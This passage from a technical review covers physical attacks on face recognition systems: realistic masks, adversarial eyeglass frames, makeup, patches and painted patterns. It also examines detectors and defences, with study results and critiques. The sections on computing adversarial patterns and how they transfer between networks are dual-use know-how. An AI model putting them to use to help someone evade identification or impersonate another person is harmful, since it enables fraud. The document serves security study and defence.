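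Also in 2010, a bank robber in the United States wore a realistic mask, and police arrested an innocent man. Chen, Lyu and colleagues describe this as impersonation, but their short account doesn't establish that the robber meant to look like him. A mask of an invented face could cause the same mistake if it happened to resemble someone. They also mention a fraudster who reportedly wore a mask to impersonate the French defence minister and took tens of millions from his victims. As in the robbery, the mask deceived human viewers. The fraudster needed to look like one particular man, but he appeared in video calls, where a small or blurred picture hides many faults.

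In a recent case of concealment, US prosecutors have charged a 40-year-old man with robbing two Florida banks of about $5,450 in August and September 2026 while wearing a silicone mask of a bearded old man, according to Yeniçağ's *ABD'de bir hırsız yaşlı adam maskesi takıp iki banka soydu*. Life.ru's *Дедушка оказался не прост* adds that a court sentenced him in 2018 for five robberies in Texas, in which he wore a similar disguise. Investigators watched the suspect and saw him repaint the roof of his car the day after the second robbery, and searches then turned up two masks. Neither report mentions face recognition or whether the cashiers noticed anything odd. Even if a mask doesn't fool cashiers, a robber benefits if it keeps witnesses and cameras from recording his real face.

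Demonstrations of successful attacks on automated systems are easier to find than crimes. Jia and colleagues show a 3D-printed head unlocking Android phones and a mask unlocking an iPhone X. Searches of news from 2025 and 2026 found no confirmed crime in which a worn mask defeated face recognition software. Some may have gone unreported because a bank or an airport has little reason to publicise them, or unnoticed because a system that accepts an impostor records an ordinary visit by the person he copied.

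## Glasses, patches and makeup computed to fool the software

Glasses, patches and makeup can fool a face recognition system if the attacker uses software to compute a pattern for them that shifts the network's output towards a wrong answer. Unlike a custom silicone mask, which impersonates someone by copying that person's face, they don't have to make the wearer look like someone else. A bystander still sees the wearer's own face with something added.

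In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) put a pattern computed to fool face recognition software on the frames of a pair of glasses. Each network they attacked has a fixed list of people. It outputs a probability for each person on the list and picks the one with the highest, rather than comparing the face with a single stored image. Even a stranger's face gets a name from the list, unless the operator sets a minimum probability.

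### The attacker's objective

A recognition network is a long calculation on the pixels of an image. With full access to it, software can work out how a slight change of colour at any point on the frames would raise or lower the target's probability, and then improve the pattern step by step. Sharif and colleagues searched for the pattern r that minimises

Σ L(f(x + r), t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

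The sum runs over many photographs x of the wearer, and x + r is a photograph with the patterned frames added. The network outputs the probabilities f(x + r), and the loss L falls as the probability of the target t rises. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the two penalties.

Summing the loss over many photographs favours a pattern that still works when the wearer moves. In an invented example where L is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, a pattern that gives the target 0.99 in one photograph and 0.10 in another has a total loss of 2.31. A pattern that gives 0.80 in both has a total loss of 0.45, so it is preferred.

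Total variation (TV) penalises abrupt colour changes. Sharif and colleagues include it because colours in natural images mostly change gradually, and a camera may not accurately capture sharp differences between adjacent points.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each pixel, it multiplies together the distances from the pixel's colour to each colour on a list of printable ones. If the pixel matches any of them, one distance is zero, so the product is zero. The NPS is the sum of these products over all the pixels.

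The penalties matter because a physical attacker cannot control exact pixel values. When the team let the software change the whole face in a digital image, the altered image fooled the network every time, with an average change of 1.7 units per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, which would overwhelm such a small change. Glasses allow much larger changes in a small area, about 6% of the image.

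For concealment, the first term refers to the wearer's own identity and changes sign, so the optimization lowers the probability that the software assigns to the correct person. The disguise succeeds if the software picks anyone else on its list.

### Six impersonations on two networks

Sharif and colleagues trained one network to recognise 10 people and another to recognise 143. Both groups included the three authors who wore the glasses. This made impersonation harder for them than for an outsider, because the networks had been trained to recognise them and did so in every test image without the glasses.

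The team photographed the wearers in a room without exterior windows, taking 30 to 50 images per session. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The software picked each target at random.

| Network | Wearer | Target | Images that matched | Matched above the threshold | Target's mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | White man, 41 | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% | 0.78 |
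| 10 people | South Asian woman, 24 | A male co-author, 24 | 88% | 75% | 0.75 |
| 10 people | Middle Eastern man, 24 | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 143 people | White man, 41 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |
| 143 people | South Asian woman, 24 | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% | 0.08 |
| 143 people | Middle Eastern man, 24 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |

(For Daly, the paper gives 0.99 in one place and 0.90 in another. Only the first fits comfortably with every image exceeding a threshold of 0.90.)

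The thresholds are minimum probabilities, 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger one, and they explain part of the spread. The impersonation of Jovovich averaged 0.78, a little below the threshold, so nearly half of the images that matched no longer counted. The woman who impersonated her co-author had a slightly lower average, but 75% of her images still counted, so most of them must have scored high and the rest very low.

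The wearer who tried to impersonate Clive Owen may have done poorly because he was the only person in the 10-person network's training set who wore glasses. The network may have learned to associate glasses with him. He needed frames enlarged to 10% of the image both to conceal his identity from that network and to impersonate Owen. The 143-person network identified him as Daly every time, even with the smaller frames.

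That doesn't explain the result for Colin Powell. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some targets are particularly hard for some wearers, but six pairs are too few to show why. Resemblance doesn't obviously explain it, since the software matched a man to Jovovich in most images. The number of people a network can recognize doesn't obviously explain it either, because the larger network produced two perfect results. In digital tests, patterned glasses succeeded in every impersonation on both networks, so the problem seems to arise somewhere between the computed pattern and the camera's image.

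Sharif and colleagues note that one success in six may be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts. But no image from the two weak impersonations passed the threshold, so there is no sign that more attempts would have helped.

All three wearers could also conceal their identities, in 80% to 100% of images, although the 80% required the enlarged frames.

### Frames that resemble real designs

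The same team later replaced the penalty for abrupt colours with examples of real eyewear. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, a generator network produces frame patterns, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to output 1 for real designs and 0 for generated ones. The team trained the generator to make the discriminator output 1 and to make the face recognition network err. Giving more weight to causing recognition errors produces stronger attacks but less realistic frames.

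The three authors wore the glasses again, this time against four networks, and moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. The networks classified them as the target in an average of 68% of the video images, compared with 31% for the 2016 method under the same conditions. For concealment, the average was 97% with the new method and 67% with the 2016 method.

The 68% is an average over twelve pairings of a wearer with a network, but the team tried 22 targets to get those twelve results. When an impersonation failed, the wearer tried another random target, and one wearer tried four. The failures were mainly due to colours close to pure black or white in the pattern. If the ten abandoned targets count as zero, the average falls to about 37%. A strict threshold would lower it to about 20%.

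The 68% figure is a reasonable guide for an intruder who can pass as any employee, if the system at the door has no strict threshold. It is not a reasonable guide for a thief with a stolen phone, who must pass as the owner. The comparison with the 2016 method also appears to favour the newer method, because the older patterns seem to have been tested only on targets for which the generated patterns had already worked.

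On two of the networks, turning or tilting the head by 10 degrees cut the odds of success by nearly half, but on the other two, tilting it up or down raised the odds. Brightness had no clear effect, from a dim corridor to a bright shop, if the team had accounted for it when computing the pattern. When the team hadn't, one wearer's concealment rate dropped from 88% to 40%.

An attacker may not need a pattern made specifically for him. In a digital test with 143 people, the team trained generators on 100 of them and selected ten pairs of glasses. At least one pair worked for 92% to 94% of the others, depending on the network. Such glasses would be easier to share or sell than a custom mask, but nobody wore them in this test.

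### Do the glasses look ordinary?

A man in patterned glasses easily meets the letter of Gilmer and colleagues' definition of a non-suspicious input, because his face is real and a guard can see most of it. It is less clear whether the glasses themselves would look suspicious. Sharif and colleagues concede that inconspicuousness is subjective and that only studies with people could measure it adequately, and they left such studies for later.

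Their later paper includes an online study of 301 people in the United States. The team told participants that it was developing an algorithm to design eyeglass patterns. Each participant saw 15 real and 15 attack patterns in random order, all on frames of the same shape, and labelled each pattern as real or generated.

| Patterns | Share labelled real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| Generated frames for physical attacks | 45% |
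| Frames from the 2016 method for physical attacks | 34% |

If the answer "generated" counts as an alarm, Fenaux and Kerschbaum's ζ is 0.16 for the generated frames and 0.27 for the older ones. The newer method therefore makes the frames look more like real designs, but people could still partly distinguish them from real ones. The most convincing 14% of the generated frames did as well as the better half of the real ones. An attacker could use only patterns like these, but the team chose the ones it wore by how well they fooled the network, and the most ordinary-looking patterns may be less effective.

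The study is weak evidence of what a guard would notice. The participants saw flat pictures, not glasses on a face, and they mistook real designs for generated ones 39% of the time. They were also judging how the pattern was designed. A guard may dislike a pair of glasses without suspecting an attack, or accept the colours but notice that the frames look home-made. Gilmer and colleagues argue that where a guard checks the matched photograph, an impersonator would do better with a prosthetic than with even ordinary-looking glasses.

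### How much the attacker has to know

In both eyeglass studies, the attacker had full access to the network. Real attackers seldom have this, but they can compute a pattern on their own network and hope that it also fools the target network. In tests of the generated frames on networks of a different design, concealment succeeded in 20% to 52% of video images.

In *FACESEC* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues measured separately how much each kind of knowledge helps an attacker. They digitally added patterned glasses to photographs and counted how often each network failed to recognise the person.

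| Attacker's knowledge | VGGFace | FaceNet | ArcFace, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither design nor training photographs | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Training photographs only | 28% | 16% | 3% |
| Network design only | 70% | 90% | 26% |
| Both | 99% | 100% | 98% |

Knowing the network's design helps an attacker far more than having its training photographs, so an operator who builds on a published design and keeps only the training data secret is hiding the less useful information.

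The table covers networks with a fixed list of people. Tong and colleagues also tested networks that compare embeddings, as a phone or a passport gate does, with the threshold set at a false match rate of 0.1%. An attacker with no inside knowledge did much better against these networks, and the glasses hid 79% of people from VGGFace and 54% from FaceNet. The 100 people in this test only had to avoid matching their own photograph, so these rates do not show how often glasses would help someone match a chosen target.

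An attacker without inside knowledge of a system can also query it repeatedly. Sharif and colleagues trained the online service Face++ on the same ten people, submitted digital images to it, and adjusted the glasses in the images according to the confidence scores it returned. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, although nobody physically wore the glasses. A door controlled by face recognition gives an attacker much less information, because it opens or stays shut without returning a score.

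### Makeup, patches and paint

Most of the recent physical tests of computed disguises in which the attacker lacks full access to the target system examine whether wearers can avoid being recognized. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) used FaceNet as a stand-in for the target network, ArcFace, to compute where makeup would most reduce recognition. A makeup artist then applied the computed makeup to participants, who walked along a corridor past two cameras connected to ArcFace.

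In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (September 2025), Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues presented a grey patterned patch for the forehead. They developed the pattern from ArcFace's similarity scores, without access to its internals, and then also tried it on FaceNet, which they had not queried. *Adversarial Camouflage* (March 2026) proposes painting coloured stripes or chevrons across the face to protect people from surveillance. A single pattern is meant to work on every face and on many networks.

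The table compares the physical tests of concealment, the only aim that all five studies share.

| Disguise | Knowledge of the tested network | People | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, Sharif and colleagues | Full | 3 | Wrong identity in 80–100% of images |
| Generated frames, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* | Full | 3 | Wrong identity in 81–100% of images |
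| Makeup, Guetta and colleagues | None | 20 | Recognised in 1.22% of images |
| Forehead patch on ArcFace, Kaznacheev and colleagues | Similarity scores | 10 | Wrong identity in 63–72% of images |
| The same patch on FaceNet | None | 10 | Wrong identity in 92–99% of images |
| Painted patterns, *Adversarial Camouflage* | Varies by network | 20 | Weaker than in simulation |

The makeup result is the most relevant to non-suspicious inputs. Guetta and colleagues allowed only conventional techniques and everyday colours, and stopped adding makeup once the stand-in network no longer recognised the face. ArcFace recognised the participants in 47.57% of images without makeup, 33.73% with randomly chosen natural makeup and 1.22% with the computed makeup, so the drop was due mostly to the choice of makeup rather than to wearing makeup at all. But the system already missed people in more than half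 of the images without makeup, so a gate with good light and a cooperative traveller would be a harder test.

The patch's success on FaceNet is less impressive because covering the forehead often worked without the computed pattern. In a digital test, Kaznacheev and colleagues replaced the pattern with a piece of another person's forehead, which defeated FaceNet for 68% of image pairs, against 86% for the patch. On ArcFace, the figures were 6% and 81%, so the pattern mattered much more there.

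The patch's misidentification rates in the physical test also depend on the database. An image seems to count as misidentified when an unrelated person in a large collection of celebrities scores higher than the wearer's own photograph. A short watch list has fewer people who could outscore that photograph. If the system also applies a threshold, the wearer's score against his own photograph matters more than its rank, but that score is not reported for the physical test.

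The effect of a painted pattern depends heavily on which colours are allowed. With any colours allowed, one chevron pattern cut the simulated recognition accuracy of an IResNet50 network to 53% and that of TransFace, a newer transformer network, to 47%. With a limited set of colours, the best chevrons computed on TransFace left both at about 95%. One version of FaceNet did badly in both cases, with 2% accuracy when any colours were allowed and 32% with the limited set. In a test using 1,120 photographs of 20 people with three patterns, the effect was smaller than in the simulations, but the simulations had mostly ranked the patterns and networks correctly.

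A guard would notice both the patch and the stripes. Kaznacheev and colleagues argue that people wear sensors and decorations on the forehead, but a patterned rectangle there is still unusual at an airport. Painted stripes stand out in most places other than football matches. People might use either disguise where cameras are unattended or where being noticed carries no penalty, such as at a demonstration.

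Computed makeup for impersonation has had less testing. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes a lipstick method that needs photographs of both the wearer and the person being impersonated, and a new calculation for each pair. Guetta and colleagues mention that another team attached a patch of printed eye shadow to one person, but they consider the patch too noticeable.

Textured masks offer more room for a pattern. Kaznacheev and colleagues cite a patterned fabric mask, of the kind people wear against infection, that lowered ArcFace's average similarity score by 0.554 on a set of celebrity photographs. In the invented phone example, that drop would take the owner's score from 0.71 to about 0.16, below the threshold of 0.40. *Adversarial Camouflage* reports that another team has computed 3D-printed masks that can get past some presentation attack detection as well as the face comparison, but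 they require specialised printing and a precise fit.

Some attacks change the image without physically altering the face. *Adversarial Camouflage* mentions one that projects a pattern of light onto the skin, which requires a projector and controlled lighting. A reflection attack from October 2026 is a boundary case because what alters the image is between the face and the camera, but it still happens in front of the camera and so fits the definition of a presentation attack. A guard looking directly at the attacker would see a genuine face, while one watching the camera feed might see something strange. Whether the input is non-suspicious therefore depends on which guard is judging it and whether anyone notices the object causing the reflection.

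### Success in one image or in all of them

Most of these rates are measured per image, so the same rate has different implications for impersonating someone and for avoiding recognition. A door may open at the first match, so an impersonator needs only one successful image, while someone avoiding a watch list must go unmatched in every image.

Guetta and colleagues consider a recognition rate of 1.22% low enough for a realistic system to miss the wearer. Their cameras recorded ten images a second. If the images were independent, the system would have a 71% chance of recognising the wearer at least once in ten seconds (1 − 0.9878¹⁰⁰). Successive images are very similar, so the real chance is probably lower.

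An operator who raised the alarm after a single match would also stop many innocent people, so might wait for several matches. Over 100 images, the system would recognise a participant about 48 times on average without makeup and about once with it. If ten matches were required, the makeup would almost always prevent an alarm.

### Few wearers and narrow conditions

In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven papers on worn attacks, some against software that detects people rather than faces. The largest physical test had ten participants. Two papers had one participant each, and another didn't give a number. Four papers gave no demographic information. The wearers were often the researchers or their friends and colleagues.

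Small tests can show that an attack is possible, which was the main aim of the 2016 paper, but they are poor evidence of how often it works. By the same reasoning as for the eight silicone masks, a disguise that works for only 37% of people would still succeed three times out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three successes cannot rule out a rate that low. Twenty out of twenty would rule out anything below about 86%. Colleagues from one laboratory are also not a random sample.

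Albert and colleagues add that an attack may interact with skin colour or texture, which researchers can't discover without varied participants. This applies especially to makeup and paint, whose visible colour depends partly on the skin underneath. They also argue that digital results cannot replace physical ones. The eyeglass study supports them, since impersonations that always worked digitally succeeded only 16% of the time in physical tests for two of the six pairs.

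The test conditions are also often narrow. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that the controlled room they used is more like an indoor access-control setting than a street with a camera. Kaznacheev and colleagues list results for both indoor light and daylight, but they describe the test as indoor only in their limitations section.

In security testing, an exaggerated success rate leads to unnecessary caution, but the consequences are worse for people who rely on a disguise to avoid surveillance. Albert and colleagues report that advocates have approached several of them about using such techniques in high-risk situations. A protester who trusts a pattern tested on one person may not find out that it fails until the police have identified him.

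### Training networks to resist

The usual defence is to include disguised faces in the training data so that the network learns to recognise the person anyway. The study that introduced the generated frames did this with ordinary-looking glasses that had not been computed to fool anything. The training reduced the share of people wearing such glasses whom one of its 143-person networks misidentified from 27% to 5%. But the computed frames still hid the study's three authors from the same network in at least 98% of images.

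The team also trained a separate network to detect computed attacks, and it made no errors on a test with 20 new people. With the defence again in place first, the generator then learned to fool both this detector and the face recognition network, and succeeded in 90% to 100% of digital attempts. People labelled 43% of the resulting frames real, compared with 49% when the generator did not have to fool the detector.

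A stronger form of training uses computed attacks from the start. At each step, software finds a pattern that misleads the current network, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. Tong and colleagues tested a version that places computed rectangles on the face, a training method that earlier work had found very effective against patterned glasses. They retrained five networks this way and attacked them with glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and fabric face masks bearing a grid of colours.

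Protection against one disguise did not extend to the others. The retrained VGGFace recognised more than 70% of people with glasses or stickers but remained very vulnerable to the fabric masks. Against FaceNet, the masks' success rate fell from 100% to 24%, while glasses and stickers remained considerably more effective. The masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. These attacks were simulated and aimed to avoid recognition, and a real mask that creases and moves might be less effective.

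An operator could train on several kinds of disguise, but would still have to guess which kind an attacker will choose next. The choice of network also matters. Glasses made with no inside knowledge hid only 3% of people from the largest ArcFace network on a fixed list, and the painted patterns of 2026 had mixed results against transformers. These results don't imply much protection if the attacker obtains the network, since glasses made with full knowledge of it hid 98%.

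## Detecting a disguise in an ordinary camera image

Besides training a recognition network to resist disguises, an operator can add a detector that rejects disguised faces. The cheapest kind is software that analyses the colour image the camera already records. A single-image detector searches only this live image for traces of foreign material. A comparison-based detector also uses the enrolled photograph of the person the user claims to be.

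### Traces of material in one image

A single-image detector first finds, crops and aligns the face, as face recognition does. It then computes features, which are numbers that describe the surface of the face, and a classifier turns them into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system treats the presentation as an attack. Developers train the classifier on images labelled as genuine or as attacks.

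The local binary pattern is an older kind of feature that can be worked out by hand. The software compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for each brighter neighbour and 0 for each of the others. The eight digits form a binary number between 0 and 255. A dark pore surrounded by lighter skin gives 11111111, or 255. The software then counts how often each number occurs in each part of the face. Smooth silicone has few pores and printed cloth has a regular weave, so both should produce different counts from skin.

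Newer detectors are neural networks that learn their own features, which can include edges, gloss and uneven colour as well as texture. *MixNet for Generalized Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Sanghvi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) maps the parts of an image that most affected its network's output. For masks, these were the openings at the eyes and mouth, and patterns on the cheeks and forehead. Manasa and colleagues attribute the detection of their printed nylon masks to blurring, stretching and loss of fine texture.

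Some of the cues that expose a photograph are missing from a worn disguise. Raha and Chae (2025), in *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image*, trained a small network on prints, screens and printed paper masks. The average of its missed-attack and false-alarm rates was 2.7% on the developers' own data. The network relies partly on the background, because paper or a screen often surrounds a fake face, but a person in makeup stands in front of an ordinary background. The software also shrinks each image to 32 by 32 pixels, which leaves very little skin texture to examine.

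Kotwal and colleagues built a detector for old-age makeup that uses shape and texture features from several layers of a network. It classified 93% of presentations correctly. But detecting traces of makeup isn't enough to distinguish an impostor from someone wearing everyday makeup.

### Subtracting the enrolled photograph

Rathgeb and colleagues built their comparison-based detector for this problem. A recognition network turns the live image into an embedding u and the enrolled photograph into an embedding v, each a list of 512 numbers. The software subtracts one list from the other, element by element:

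d = u − v

A classifier called a support vector machine then compares d with the differences d₁, d₂, … from its training examples:

score = b + Σ wᵢ · exp(−γ ‖d − dᵢ‖²)

Training sets the constant b and the weights wᵢ, which are positive for attacks and negative for genuine pairs. The constant γ determines how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. A difference close to those of known attacks therefore gets a high score. The software rescales all scores to between 0 and 1.

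The subtraction keeps information that the similarity score discards. If both embeddings have length 1, then

‖d‖² = 2 − 2 · s(u, v)

so the length of d contains the same information as the score, and only its direction is new. In the invented phone example, the owner scored 0.71 and the stranger in makeup scored 0.43, which gives squared lengths of 0.58 and 1.14. The phone's threshold of 0.40 allows up to 1.20, so both get in. A classifier could reject the stranger by setting a stricter limit on length, but that would only amount to a higher threshold. It could also reject her because her difference points in a direction typical of imitations, even if it is no longer than an innocent user's.

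The detector doesn't have to find any pigment, so the design can work on makeup that looks completely natural. Someone who copies the target's colouring and eyebrows may still have different facial proportions, which can affect the embedding differently from a change of lipstick.

Rathgeb and colleagues had too few real makeup attacks to train on, so they generated 3,290 artificial ones. For each, they paired a photograph of a person without makeup with one of a heavily made-up celebrity. Software warped the first face until its landmarks matched those of the second, which imitates how contouring changes a face's apparent shape. A generator network then transferred the celebrity's makeup onto the warped face. The genuine training examples were pairs of unaltered photographs of the same person.

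The team tested the detector on the real makeup in the MIFS dataset. The table gives equal error rates, which are the error rates at the threshold where the missed-attack rate equals the false-alarm rate.

| What the classifier used | Images | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace embedding | Live image only | 38.8% |
| Texture (local binary patterns) | Both | 33.8% |
| Estimated depth | Both | 21.9% |
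| Positions of facial landmarks | Both | 16.4% |
| FaceNet embeddings | Both | 3.3% |
| ArcFace embeddings | Both | 0.7% |

With ArcFace, adding the enrolled photograph reduced the error from 38.8% to 0.7%. The 38.8% figure makes single-image detection look worse than it is, because recognition networks learn to ignore changes in the skin, which makes ArcFace embeddings poorly suited to detecting makeup. A network trained to detect it might do much better. Landmarks did better than texture, which fits the idea that an imitator can copy a target's colouring more easily than her proportions.

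### Three missed attacks out of 428

The test measured how well the detector told imitations from genuine attempts, rather than faces with makeup from faces without it. An equal error rate of 0.7% corresponds to three missed attacks out of 428. At a threshold where the detector missed 5% of attacks, it raised false alarms on 0.36% of genuine pairs.

The genuine set consisted of same-person pairs from MIFS and 529 pairs from the older FERET collection. Some of the MIFS pairs had makeup on one or both faces, but Rathgeb and colleagues don't report how many. They also note that MIFS photographs of the same person hardly vary. The 0.36% is therefore weak evidence of how often the detector would stop a woman who enrolled with a bare face and arrived at a real gate a year later in her usual makeup, under different light.

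Another problem is that every attack pair shows two different people, while every genuine pair shows one person twice. A classifier could therefore do well just by telling people apart, which the face comparison already does. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the commercial system that the team tested accepted only 27 of the 428 imitations and rejected the other 401. The detector missed three attacks, but these may not be among the 27, so it missed between 0% and 11% of the imitations that the comparison accepted. At most three imitations would get past both components, compared with 27 past the comparison alone, which is a real improvement. The 2021 imitations by skilled artists would be a harder test, because more than two thirds of them match at the same setting.

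The method also depends on a trustworthy enrolled photograph. Suppose a fraudster obtained a passport with a photograph of himself in disguise, as in one half of the museum experiment. If he wears the same disguise at the gate, u and v are nearly equal, and the detector finds almost nothing. The same can happen when people enrol from home and nobody checks their faces.

Someone hiding from a watch list claims no identity, so the detector has no reference photograph to subtract. The system could use the closest entry on the list, but if the disguise works, that entry may show someone else. Taraghi and colleagues argue that needing paired images makes such detectors less practical in open settings.

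### Removing the makeup by software

In *Revealing True Identity*, Arab, Azadi Moghadam and colleagues (2020) create a substitute for the missing photograph from the live image. Their software removes the makeup digitally and checks how much the face has changed.

A small network first passes faces with little or no makeup as genuine. The team set this network's threshold so that it missed no attacks in a validation set. A generator network then redraws the remaining faces without makeup. During training, a second generator puts the makeup back on, and the software penalises any difference between the result and the original image, including differences in features taken from a recognition network. These penalties make the first generator less likely to change the person's identity.

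The last step compares local binary patterns before and after the removal:

φ = Σ min(h_before, h_after)

Here h_before and h_after are the counts for each pattern, and the sum is over all patterns. If the counts in each image add up to 1, φ is 1 for identical textures and falls as they become less similar. A low value suggests that the makeup was hiding a different-looking face. Everyday makeup should lower φ less, so the method can in principle accept it. But the redrawn face is only an estimate of the bare face, since the software has no image of the person without makeup.

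A professional artist made up the participants, 73 people in all, in four styles: old age, contouring, a fake moustache, and heavy makeup over most of the face. The test set contained 47 attacks and 127 genuine images, 40 of them with cosmetic makeup. Everyday makeup thus accounts for 31% of the genuine set, a share that is unknown for the Darmstadt test. (The paper's totals don't quite add up. It lists 40 cosmetic images overall, but 47 across the validation and test sets.)

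The system missed one of 47 attacks (2.13%) and raised false alarms on three genuine images (2.37%). The missed attack used a fake moustache, and the false alarms were mostly due to distortions in the redrawn faces. With only 47 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the missed-attack rate extends to about 11%.

Those results also depend on a second camera that records short-wave infrared. With colour alone, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 96.9% to 71.7%. "Positive" probably means a genuine face here, because the percentages match 123 and 91 of the 127 genuine images but no whole number of the 47 attacks. If so, they show how many genuine faces pass at a threshold that stops every attack, and the colour-only version rejects 36 of the 127 genuine images, or 28%.

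Arab and colleagues assumed the system would be unattended, so their makeup didn't need to look plausible to a person, and some of it would not count as a non-suspicious input. The four styles also change a face without copying a chosen target, so the test is more relevant to concealment than to impersonation.

### Seven parts of a face

Taraghi and colleagues returned to the single-image design in April 2026. A disguise may change the nose and leave the forehead bare, so their detector examines the face in parts.

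One network first processes the whole face. The software uses that network's calculations to produce a heat map of the areas that most influenced the result. It then cuts the face into seven patches: the forehead, each eye, each cheek, the nose, and the mouth with the chin. A separate small network reduces each patch to 16 numbers, which the software multiplies by a weight taken from the heat map. A final classifier combines the seven weighted lists.

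The training objective also pulls genuine faces close together in feature space and pushes disguised ones away. This suits the problem because disguises vary too widely to form a group of their own.

The team tested the detector on its 853 disguise pictures and 719 ordinary faces. The disguise pictures show 635 people and come from the web and makeup artists' Instagram pages. The team split the people into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until it had tested on every group. On average, the detector missed 6.8% of disguises and raised false alarms on 11.1% of ordinary faces, with an equal error rate of 9.8%. ViTranZFAS, an earlier detector built on a vision transformer, had an equal error rate of 15.2% on the same pictures.

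Examining parts of the face helped only modestly. On a single split of the data, the two error rates averaged 10.4% for the whole-face network, 10.0% for the unweighted patches and 7.8% for the weighted patches. The team used this split to choose the design, so the five-group average of 9.0% is a better estimate of its performance.

The error rates are much higher than the Darmstadt detector's 0.7%, but they come from a different task. The disguises include prosthetics, the image quality varies greatly, and the detector has no enrolled photograph. Taraghi and colleagues name blur, poor light and compression as notable causes of error, since these destroy the fine texture the detector relies on.

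The true performance could also be worse than reported. The disguised and genuine pictures came from partly different sources, with Flickr and a celebrity collection supplying only genuine faces. A network could learn some of the differences between a makeup artist's publicity shot and a holiday snapshot, which wouldn't help it detect disguises at a gate where one camera photographs everyone.

### Kinds of attack the detector was trained on

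Taraghi and colleagues also tested their detector on SiW-Mv2, a public collection of videos that covers 14 kinds of attack. They trained it on all 14 kinds and tested it on different people. The table shows the share of attacks that their detector and an earlier one, SRENet, caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Kind of attack | SRENet | Taraghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Makeup that imitates another person | 80% | 100% |
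| Makeup that hides the wearer's identity | 100% | 100% |
| Other cosmetics | 88% | 92% |
| Silicone masks | 34% | 25% |
| Transparent masks | 100% | 43% |

With false alarms limited to 1%, the new detector caught all of the imitation makeup but only a quarter of the silicone masks, although it was trained on both. For silicone masks, the paper also reports that the two error rates average 2.7%. Both figures can be true if a few genuine faces score as more suspicious than most of the masks. A threshold strict enough to spare those faces also lets most of the masks through, while a slightly looser one catches nearly all the masks but raises a few more false alarms. A gate that can tolerate only 1% false alarms could not use the looser threshold.

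The makeup results are less impressive than they appear. Taraghi and colleagues criticise existing datasets for including few people and exaggerated makeup, and their detector did much worse on the more varied pictures from the web.

### Disguises left out of training

An attacker can choose a kind of disguise that the detector was not trained on. Sanghvi and colleagues measured how much this helps the attacker, using MixNet, a detector that combines the scores of three smaller networks, one each for prints, replays and masks. The only masks in its training data were silicone ones from 65 internet videos. The team tested it on silicone masks from another collection and on four other kinds of mask.

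The table gives missed-attack rates for MixNet and for an ordinary network of the same type (DenseNet) trained only to separate genuine faces from attacks.

| Test material | Ordinary network | MixNet |
|---|---|---|
| Silicone masks, same collection as in training | 11.1% | 2.9% |
| Silicone masks, different collection | 23.1% | 11.5% |
| Paper masks, not in training | 26.1% | 4.5% |
| Half masks, not in training | 39.9% | 21.6% |
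| Mannequin heads, not in training | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| Transparent masks, not in training | 92.9% | 81.6% |

Across all attacks, MixNet's missed-attack rate rose from 1.8% on familiar material to 36.9% on the new test. Most of the increase came from transparent masks, which would make poor disguises anyway because they leave the wearer's own face visible. Without them, the rate would be about 13%, weighting the other kinds of attack by their number of videos.

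The two silicone rows are more worrying for a gate, because MixNet missed four times as many masks of the same material when they came from a different collection. It missed fewer of the paper masks and mannequin heads than of the silicone masks in that second collection, so a new kind of disguise isn't necessarily harder to detect than a familiar one in new conditions. The results are from 2020, and the second silicone collection had only 27 videos of 12 people.

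Manasa and colleagues recently tested five published detectors on images of nylon masks, a type of mask the detectors had never trained on. Each detector had four versions, trained on different combinations of three public datasets. The table gives the averages for masks worn over a person's face. The third column is the standard deviation across the four versions, in percentage points.

| Detector | Equal error rate | Variation between versions | False alarms when it misses 5% of masks |
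|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 2.0% | 0.9 | 1.9% |
| DGUA | 3.4% | 2.8 | 3.4% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 2.3 | 10.4% |
| LMFD | 12.6% | 0.9 | 16.5% |
| GACD | 17.4% | 20.8 | 32.6% |

The best two detectors handled an unfamiliar mask well. GACD's results varied so much between versions that its average means little, and an operator could not have known in advance whether a given version was good.

These error rates look much better than MixNet's, but the two teams set their thresholds differently. Sanghvi and colleagues fixed the threshold on the training data before testing the new masks, as an operator would have to do. An equal error rate uses the threshold that works best on the test images, so it measures how well a detector could tell masks from genuine users if somebody already had examples to adjust it with. With a threshold chosen beforehand, the five detectors might have missed far more nylon masks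 or stopped far more genuine users.

A detector's ranking can also change with how the mask is presented. When mannequins wore the masks, CF's equal error rate rose from 2.0% to 6.7%, and DGUA had the lowest rate, 4.2%. Manasa and colleagues suggest that the lack of natural facial movement made CF less stable.

### Large pretrained models

Some developers take a large model trained on a vast number of general images and adapt it to faces. They hope this broad training will help it recognise disguises it has never seen. FLIP is one such detector, built on a model that learned to match pictures with written descriptions.

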